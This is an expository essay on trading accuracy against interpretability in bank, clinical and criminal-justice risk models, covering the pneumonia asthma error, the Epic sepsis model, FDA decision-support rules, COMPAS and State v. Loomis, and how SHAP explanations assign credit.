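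The OCC's framework adds to existing practice and sets no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may classify its AI by the possible consequences, how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it, instead of by technical sophistication. A scorecard and an ensemble that make the same lending decisions under the same oversight would then fall into the same risk class. The April guidance treats the ensemble as inherently riskier.

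European supervisors have stated a clearer preference for simplicity, at least for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which the European Banking Authority advised banks to avoid too many inputs, inputs that add no significant information, and overly complex models where simpler ones give similar results. This advice resembles Rudin's proposed ban on complex models when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, but it isn't law.

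On the Lending Club data, this advice would count against XGBoost. The credit-card data are less clear, because a supervisor may regard results that differ by 0.004 as similar, while a bank with millions of customers may find that the lead brings a worthwhile profit.

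## Clinical risk models: accuracy, hidden errors and medical device rules

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to try the network on patients. Another of their methods, which learned simple rules, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and they assumed the network had learned the same thing.

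London discusses this asthma pattern. It held in the records because these patients had usually gone straight to intensive care. Their risk is much higher without hospital care, so a hospital couldn't safely use the pattern to decide whom to send home.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the network, such as retraining it without the asthma input, but they were more worried about errors they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

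Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. Its additive model had one term for each of 46 inputs and ten more for pairs of inputs. A patient with an average risk of about 10% has a total score of −2.2. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise that patient's risk to about 23%. The graph for asthma showed that it subtracted points, so anyone looking through the graphs could see the error. A developer can fix it by deleting the term or redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk.

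The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on the American Association for the Advancement of Science website, the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody noticed because the rule-learning method hadn't found it. Training an interpretable model alongside a complex one may therefore expose only some of the complex model's errors.

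A graph can show that something is odd without showing why. The heart rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no recorded values in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero. The researchers were less sure why risk jumped at age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model.

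Caruana and colleagues also tested their method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table shows the AUCs.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

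The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and tied with boosting on readmission. But the readmission model has nearly 4,000 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients by listing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the previous year. A doctor can check a list like that, but probably nobody will search 4,000 graphs for another error like the asthma one.

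AUC does not reveal such errors when the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. The asthma term helps the model predict who died, so correcting it would probably lower the AUC slightly. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022), like London, judges the model by its purpose. He considers the uncorrected model suitable for an insurer, but says it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

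### Reviews of clinical prediction models

Two datasets are too few to show how much accuracy doctors usually give up by choosing an interpretable model. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning on clinical data. Fifty-eight reported usable AUCs, giving 282 comparisons.

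The reviewers considered a comparison to be at low risk of bias only if the researchers had validated both models soundly and treated them alike when selecting variables, handling continuous measurements, choosing candidate inputs and correcting for rare outcomes. About half of the comparisons met all five conditions, and among these the average difference between the two approaches was zero. In the others, machine learning had an advantage equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

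That pattern fits Rudin's complaint that researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but it doesn't prove that machine learning never helps. The confidence interval for the sounder comparisons is wide enough to include a change in AUC from 0.75 to anything between about 0.72 and 0.78. Half the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and flexible models tend to need more data than that. The most common machine-learning method was the single classification tree, which did worse than the others and is often interpretable.

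Logistic regression may also have performed below its potential. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked whether its inputs needed curves instead of straight lines, and fitting those curves is the main thing an additive model provides. And 79% of the studies did not discuss calibration, although a doctor who reads "10% risk" needs that number to be right.

Recent reviews of single conditions disagree about which approach performs better. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers stroke patients who recover poorly even though surgeons reopen the blocked artery. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) covers leaks after stomach cancer surgery. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (2025) found that, for patients who have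 had a heart attack, random forests and deep learning did very well on their training data but worse than logistic regression on validation data.

| Outcome | Regression, AUC | Machine learning, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recovery after stroke treatment | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Leak after stomach cancer surgery | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Major cardiac event after a heart attack | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The surgery result comes from only two machine-learning models and four regressions, and the difference could be due to chance. In the stroke review, individual machine-learning models scored from 0.65 to 0.98, and regressions from 0.78 to 0.87. These reviews average results from different groups of patients, so a model can look better because its patients were easier to tell apart.

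*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) concludes that no method is best for all tabular clinical data and that better data would help more than greater model complexity. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, among the newest complex models, may not change this. They lead general benchmarks, but *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) reports that older methods perform as well on clinical tasks. Those older methods include complex models, so the result doesn't show that interpretable models match foundation models.

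### A score for seizure risk

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so staff need an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. Continuous EEG finds more seizures than short recordings. But it is laborious and costly, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025) notes that where equipment is scarce, monitoring one patient for a long time may keep others from being monitored. Hospitals therefore need a way to decide which patients to keep monitoring.

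In 2017 Aaron Struck and colleagues published a score called 2HELPS2B for this purpose. They built it with RiskSLIM, the algorithm that searches directly for whole-number points. The name is a reminder of the six items:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| Repeating patterns on one side, or independently on both | 1 |
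| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A patient with no points has a seizure risk of about 5%. The risk rises to 12% with one point, 27% with two, 50% with three and more than 95% with six or seven. A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges, for example, has two points and a risk of 27%. In a 2020 validation study, Struck and colleagues proposed one hour of EEG monitoring for patients with no points, 12 hours for those with one and at least 24 hours for those with two or more.

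Other researchers have since validated the score in critically ill patients and in people with acute brain injuries, according to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examines whether the score also predicts death in hospital and failure to wake after sedation.

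Adding up the points is easy, but a trained reader must first recognise five patterns in the recording, and two readers may disagree. Better allocation of EEG may also save staff time without saving lives. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* (2022) describes a Swiss trial in which 364 patients had either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more abnormal activity, but mortality after six months was similar in both groups.

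### Images, signals and raw records

2HELPS2B works because an expert has already turned the signal into a few named findings, whereas a neural network can start from the signal itself. A neural network can also work directly from scans, but an additive model could not fit a sensible curve to a single pixel. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* accepts that machine learning is clearly superior for medical images and text, and Christodoulou and colleagues left images and signals out of their review.

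Raw health records are a less clear case. In 2018 Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues at Google trained deep networks on the full records of about 216,000 hospital stays. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94, compared with about 0.85 for a conventional warning score. A logistic regression using the same detailed records came within about 0.02 of the networks, so most of the gain came from using more of the record. But that regression had thousands of inputs, which makes it no easier to read than the lender's 518-input model.

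Some designers use a neural network for images but make its final steps readable. In a prototype network, the model compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images, scores each for similarity and adds up the weighted scores. A radiologist can then see which earlier case a suspicious area resembles and how much that resemblance counted. In 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built such a network for breast masses. It first classifies the edge of the mass, as a radiologist would, because spiky edges suggest cancer. The researchers found that it classified edges no less accurately than an unrestricted network trained on the same data.

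A different mammography design did lose accuracy. Mirai is a complex network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. In 2024 Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues published AsymMirai, which keeps part of Mirai but bases its prediction on local differences between the left and right breasts. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with Mirai's 0.84, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. AsymMirai lets a radiologist see which tissue raised the predicted risk, but in a screening programme a gap of 0.05 could mean many missed or delayed diagnoses.

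The best clinical result so far is for EEG. In a 2024 study, Barnett and colleagues trained a prototype network to sort recordings from intensive care into six categories, including seizures and several of the patterns that 2HELPS2B counts. The network did significantly better than a comparable unrestricted one. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without its help, and their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% when they had it.

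The study never gave the professionals a model's answers without explanations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the prototypes and how much from good advice. This matters because explanations added little in most of the experiments on clinicians described earlier. Prototype networks are also only partly interpretable. A doctor can see that the model rated two recordings as similar but not why, because a neural network computes the similarity, which may depend on something the doctor would consider irrelevant.

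### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

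Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

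The model was a penalised logistic regression, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, although its failure looks like that of a black box. Like COMPAS, it was opaque to outsiders mainly because the company kept it secret. Wong and colleagues say that its use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to its poor results.

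Before any hospital switched the model on, a doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or detecting that a colleague already suspected it. That would have been much like noticing the asthma term. But a formula doesn't show the faults in the billing codes and the dating of onset, so a reviewer would need a description of how Epic had prepared its training data to find them. Even with that description, nobody could have worked out from the formula that the AUC would fall to 0.63.

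The Michigan test measured the problem, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. Epic's own test had used an outcome with the same faults as the training data. The Michigan test worked because the researchers knew what was wrong with that outcome and chose a better one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so hospitals elsewhere couldn't rely on the Michigan figure.

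In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model, which uses boosted trees. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It is more accurate and harder to interpret, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the trees, because Epic had also addressed the earlier problems with its methods and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients.

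The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set its alarm at a score of 37, but the University of Michigan had to set it at 14. Michigan would have caught fewer cases at Emory's setting. If 41 out of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model at Michigan's setting flags about 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who don't develop it. A readable formula would need the same checks, because the right setting depends on the hospital's patients. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

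### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision-support software from that category. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out the four conditions that software must meet:

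- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

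The fourth condition gives developers a reason to prefer readable models. A company that sells a scorecard can print the whole calculation beside its recommendation, and the doctor can check each line against the patient's notes. With boosted trees, the company has to find another way to show the basis for a recommendation, and a post hoc explanation may not match what the model computed.

The FDA's interpretation makes this advantage smaller than the law's wording suggests. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's 2022 guidance drew criticism. The FDA published a new version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final, but FDA guidance does not bind companies.

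To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the general approach (which may be AI), the data behind the algorithm and the results of clinical studies. The FDA makes this recommendation for simple and complex products alike, including proprietary ones. The software should also show the doctor when an individual patient's data are missing or unexpected. The FDA adds that it helps to show clearly how the logic applied to that patient, but it doesn't require a model that the doctor could work through by hand.

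A company with a complex model could therefore try to qualify through good documentation and test results. Under the guidance, however, recommendations should be based on information whose meaning the doctor can understand. Even an additive model would have difficulty meeting that standard if it had thousands of obscure inputs.

Other parts of the rule apply however readable the model is. Software that analyses a mammogram or an EEG is a device even if it uses prototypes. A 2HELPS2B calculator might avoid this if a neurologist reads the EEG and types in the findings, since the FDA treats a clinician's annotated report as medical information. The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry can't review the reasons and is more likely to follow the software. Faruq and Deoras list sepsis alarms as examples of devices,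 and a five-line sepsis scorecard that set off an alarm would be one too.

The FDA also treats software as a device if it gives a specific instruction instead of supporting the doctor's judgement. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a tool that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the tool if it predicted a cardiac event within 24 hours.

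The FDA's approach could miss an error like the one in the pneumonia model. A company could describe its data accurately, report an AUC of 0.86 and name every input, and a doctor might still not know that the model treated asthma as protective. The doctor would need to see how asthma changed the patient's score. An additive model shows this directly, but the guidance only encourages companies to show it.

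## Criminal justice: simple risk scores, proprietary tools and the right to inspect them

Many American judges and parole boards consult COMPAS, a secret score that estimates whether someone will commit another crime. According to *Psychological AI*, courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. Its maker is Equivant, formerly Northpointe.

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft report for a New Mexico jail, describes how COMPAS works. COMPAS combines the answers to 137 questions about a person's criminal record, social life and attitudes into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk and 8 to 10 as high. Separate scales predict any reoffending, violent reoffending and misconduct in custody. Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS for decisions about pretrial release, sentencing or the management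 of prisoners.

Each scale uses only some of the answers. The scale for violent reoffending has five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work or education. The company has published this list and an outline of the formula, but not the weights. The outline may not be exact. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* raises the possibility that COMPAS transforms the two ages in an undisclosed way before weighting them.

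These secret weights made it hard for Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, to challenge a mistake. A parole board denied him parole in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). He discovered that a staff member had answered "yes" to a question when the right answer was "no", but to show that this mattered, he needed to know how much the question counted toward his score.

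Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how Rodríguez got around the problem. After many years in prison, he knew other inmates with similar backgrounds, and some showed him their results. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19. Rodríguez still couldn't persuade anyone to correct his score, so he went back to the board in 2017, argued for parole despite it, and this time succeeded.

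### How short models compare with COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was about as accurate for defendants in Broward County, Florida, as a linear model that used only two facts, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. This may make COMPAS's secrecy harder to defend. Dressel and Farid contrast their two facts with COMPAS's 137, which exaggerates the difference because no single COMPAS scale uses all 137.

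They also asked 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

CORELS, the algorithm that searches for the best short rule list, produced the following model from Broward records:

1. Predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences.
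3. Otherwise, predict an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences.
4. Predict no arrest for everyone else.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) report in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* that COMPAS was no more accurate than simple models of this kind. They then ran a broader comparison, using data on 1,954 people from Broward and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six categories of crime over six months and over two years. The table gives the AUCs for predicting any new crime within two years.

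| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Three-line scorecard (RiskSLIM) | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | Not tested |

The Public Safety Assessment is a published points system that several states and large cities use before trial. In Broward, the results varied by about 0.02 between test samples, so the order of the top three models means little. In Kentucky, XGBoost came first on all twelve tasks, 0.004 to 0.015 ahead of the best interpretable model. Wang and colleagues call the models' performance approximately equal. The lead is probably real, given how many people are in the data, but it is small.

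The shortest models lose more. Kentucky's three-line scorecard uses only the number of previous arrests that led to a conviction:

| Previous arrests | Points | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 12% |
| Two | 1 | 27% |
| Three or four | 2 | 50% |
| Five or more | 3 | 73% |

This card does about as well as the seven-factor Public Safety Assessment, but its AUC is 0.051 below XGBoost's. An interpretable additive model with 14 inputs recovers most of that gap, with an AUC of 0.748, so a court can use an interpretable model that is more accurate than the card.

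Broward's scorecard converts points to risks in the same way. It gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four previous misdemeanour charges, and having any charge in the past three years. If a clerk wrongly recorded a recent charge for a defendant with one other point, the defendant could immediately show that the error raised the predicted risk from 27% to 50%. Rodríguez had to find a near-identical prisoner to show anything similar.

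The new models have an advantage in the comparison with COMPAS because Wang and colleagues trained them on people from the same county. Northpointe appears to have developed COMPAS for people on parole, whereas Broward used it before trial. Training location matters a great deal. XGBoost's AUC in Broward fell from 0.659 to 0.617 when it was trained in Kentucky instead, and in Kentucky it fell from 0.757 to 0.689 when trained in Broward. The Explainable Boosting Machine lost about as much. These losses are several times larger than the gap between the two methods, though some of the loss may arise because the Kentucky data counted only charges that led to a conviction, while the Broward data counted all charges.

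Rudin co-wrote both the CORELS work and the study by Wang and colleagues, so independent tests are especially useful. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used parole records from Georgia. It found trade-offs between the three qualities, and no model was consistently best. Some of the disagreement may be about how big a difference has to be to count as a trade-off.

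### Why accuracy levels off

These studies suggest that even complex models can't exceed an AUC of about 0.67 in Broward and 0.76 in Kentucky when predicting any new crime within two years. One reason is that later events, such as finding work or relapsing into addiction, add noise to the outcomes. This noise also makes it more likely that an accurate simple model exists.

The records also show arrests, charges or convictions instead of crimes. Suppose that 40 of 100 people reoffend and the police arrest half of them at random. A model that predicted reoffending perfectly still couldn't tell the 20 who were arrested from the 20 who weren't. Its AUC for predicting arrest would be 0.875, counting ties as half. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, a model can raise its measured accuracy by learning where they patrol, without predicting crime any better.

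The limit on accuracy is different for other outcomes. For property crime within six months in Kentucky, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.860 and the best interpretable model had 0.851. Better information might also improve predictions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that a logistic regression ranked people more accurately when it had 15 facts about each person instead of five.

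Lin and colleagues mainly tested Dressel and Farid's finding that untrained people do as well as COMPAS. They repeated the experiment and got much the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. But participants in both experiments were told after every answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get that feedback. Nearly half the defendants in the dataset were rearrested, so overestimating risk did not lower people's accuracy much.

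The results changed when the task was to predict rearrest for violent crime, which happened to only 11% of defendants. COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time, so how well each method ranks people by risk is a better test here. Lin and colleagues also used another dataset, in which 9% of people went back to prison, and gave participants 15 facts about each person and no feedback. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who went back, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, an established checklist, and 80% when ranked by a logistic regression.

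Matching COMPAS is therefore a weak test, since its AUC in Broward was only 0.631. Statistical tools can still clearly beat unaided laypeople. In Lin and colleagues' study, the tools that did so included a checklist and a logistic regression that used at most 15 facts, so the results don't support complex models.

### Fairness and readable scores

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have been rated high risk. ProPublica also fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal record.

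That model, a post hoc explanation of COMPAS, assumed that the score changed with age in a straight line. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that this assumption was probably wrong. When they allowed for a curve, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. They couldn't be certain because the company had not published the formula, so they couldn't check it directly.

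Publishing COMPAS's formula wouldn't have settled the complaint about unequal error rates. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. In an invented example of how this can happen, a score has two levels, and in both groups 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend. If a larger share of one group has high scores, then a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders is wrongly labelled high risk.

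| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 50 | 20 |
| People with a low score | 50 | 80 |
| People who don't reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Share of those who had a high score | 33% | 11% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but people in Group A who don't reoffend are three times as likely to have a high score as those in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates. Even with a readable formula, someone has to decide which matters more.

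Being able to inspect a risk score lets people argue about which factors should count. A pending charge adds three of the 13 possible points on the Public Safety Assessment's scale for new crimes, more than any other factor. A defence lawyer can object that the defendant may be innocent of that charge. Being 22 or younger adds two points, and a judge who thinks youth should reduce a penalty can see that it has raised the risk score.

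Even a published score can have unequal effects that nobody could find by reading it. Wang and colleagues describe a Kentucky study by the economist Megan Stevenson, who found that racial disparity in pretrial release seemed to grow after the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Within each county, releases of black and white defendants rose by similar amounts, but judges in different counties responded to the scores differently, and white defendants benefited more overall. This is one reason to take seriously Eaglin's warning in *Opening the Black Box* against focusing too narrowly on reforming particular technologies.

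### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American decision on secret risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

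Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of his score because the company wouldn't reveal how it calculated the score. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his criminal history in the report, that he and the judge had seen the same report, and that he could use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong. Rodríguez's case shows the weakness of this reply, because he found a wrong answer but couldn't get anyone to act on it without the weights.

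Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the tool's workings were secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how it did so. The state said COMPAS compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis believed that being male might count as a risk factor. The court accepted the use of sex because it made predictions more accurate, but did not decide who was right about how COMPAS used it. A concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* notes that the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

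The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret;
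- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- Northpointe designed it for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

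The fall in accuracy between Kentucky and Florida suggests that the warning about validation deserves attention. But a judge who reads all five warnings still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, as the legal blog Written Description (2017) reported.

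### A right to interpretable models

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that courts should make the government justify any model that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand, since a defendant's liberty is at stake. Judges have instead tolerated secret or incomprehensible models, partly because they assume that such models work better. Garrett and Rudin say these models have no such advantage on tables of criminal records. Police and court records also contain many errors, which people can't find if the model hides them. Garrett and Rudin don't claim that courts should necessarily use AI at all.

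Courts have disagreed about whether defendants may inspect software that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeal court refused a request for independent scientists to review one such program, reasoning that nobody could sell the program if it were available for free. In 2022 New York's highest court accepted a program even though its developer had been involved in many of the studies supporting it. By contrast, a New Jersey appeal court ruled in 2021 that the defence must have access to the source code of a program called TrueAllele.

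Garrett and Rudin's best example of what inspection can achieve is from New York City, where a federal judge in 2016 ordered the medical examiner's office to disclose the code of its own DNA program. Reviewers found problems with the program's accuracy, and the office stopped using it. In 2019 a state judge held that relying on the program had been an error, and cited estimates that it could be wrong more than half the time when a sample contained DNA from four or more people.

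But this is evidence for disclosure, which is only part of what Garrett and Rudin want. Disclosing a complex model doesn't make it readable. Their accuracy argument is also much weaker for face recognition than for risk scores, because it rests mainly on tabular data, and their main example of an accurate interpretable image model identifies birds. They also go too far in claiming that nobody can assess an AI system's benefits without interpretability, since Wang and colleagues measured COMPAS's accuracy without seeing its formula. But outsiders can't check how COMPAS reached one person's score without the formula.

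A 2019 Idaho law addressed that problem for pretrial risk scores without requiring the models to be simple. It opened the data and records behind the scores to public inspection, gave defendants a right to see how a tool calculated their score, and stopped companies from using trade secrecy to withhold this information in criminal cases.

Changes to the rules of evidence would do less for people like Loomis. In August 2025 the federal courts' rules committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. Under the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027. Even then, it would apply mainly to trials. Judges generally see risk scores at bail and sentencing hearings, where most federal evidence rules don't apply. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail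 a similar reliability test, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't consider the point because Wisconsin's evidence rules don't apply at sentencing either.

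## Whether explanations made after training match what the model does

ProPublica's account of COMPAS probably went wrong because its reporters had the scores but not the formula. A bank with its own model, or a company that trains a language model, can check an explanation against what the model does, because it can run the model as often as it likes and alter its parts. How closely explanations match the model depends on the method and on the question they are meant to answer.

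### How SHAP and LIME divide the credit

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. To explain a refused loan, start with a reference applicant and change her facts, one at a time, into those of the real applicant. Record how much each change moves the model's output. Because these amounts can depend on the order of the changes, SHAP averages over every order:

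share of input i = average over all orders of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of inputs already changed when input i's turn comes, and v is the model's output at that point.

Suppose a model refuses a loan only if the applicant has both low income and high debt, and it refuses someone who has both. One way to explain the refusal is to start with a reference applicant and change her income and debt, one at a time, to match the real applicant's. If the reference applicant has neither problem, whichever change comes second causes the refusal, so averaging over the two orders gives income and debt half the blame each. If she already has high debt, only the change in income matters, so income gets all the blame.

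Analysts usually average over many reference applicants, so the answer depends on which applicants they use. The invented groups below contain only people the model would approve.

| Reference group | Neither problem | High debt only | Low income only | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approved borrowers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Approved borrowers under 25 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

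Both rows are calculated correctly for the same applicant and model, yet they rank different reasons first. A lender with a scorecard also has to choose whom to compare an applicant with, but anyone can see the points and redo the comparison. A SHAP chart that doesn't name its reference group is incomplete, and few readers would notice.

The SHAP calculation also runs the model on people who don't exist. With 23 inputs, as in the FICO data, there are about 8.4 million combinations of changed and unchanged facts, so SHAP programs sample them or, for tree ensembles, use mathematical shortcuts. Some combinations are unrealistic, such as a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. Neither training nor use requires the model to be accurate for such people, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation.

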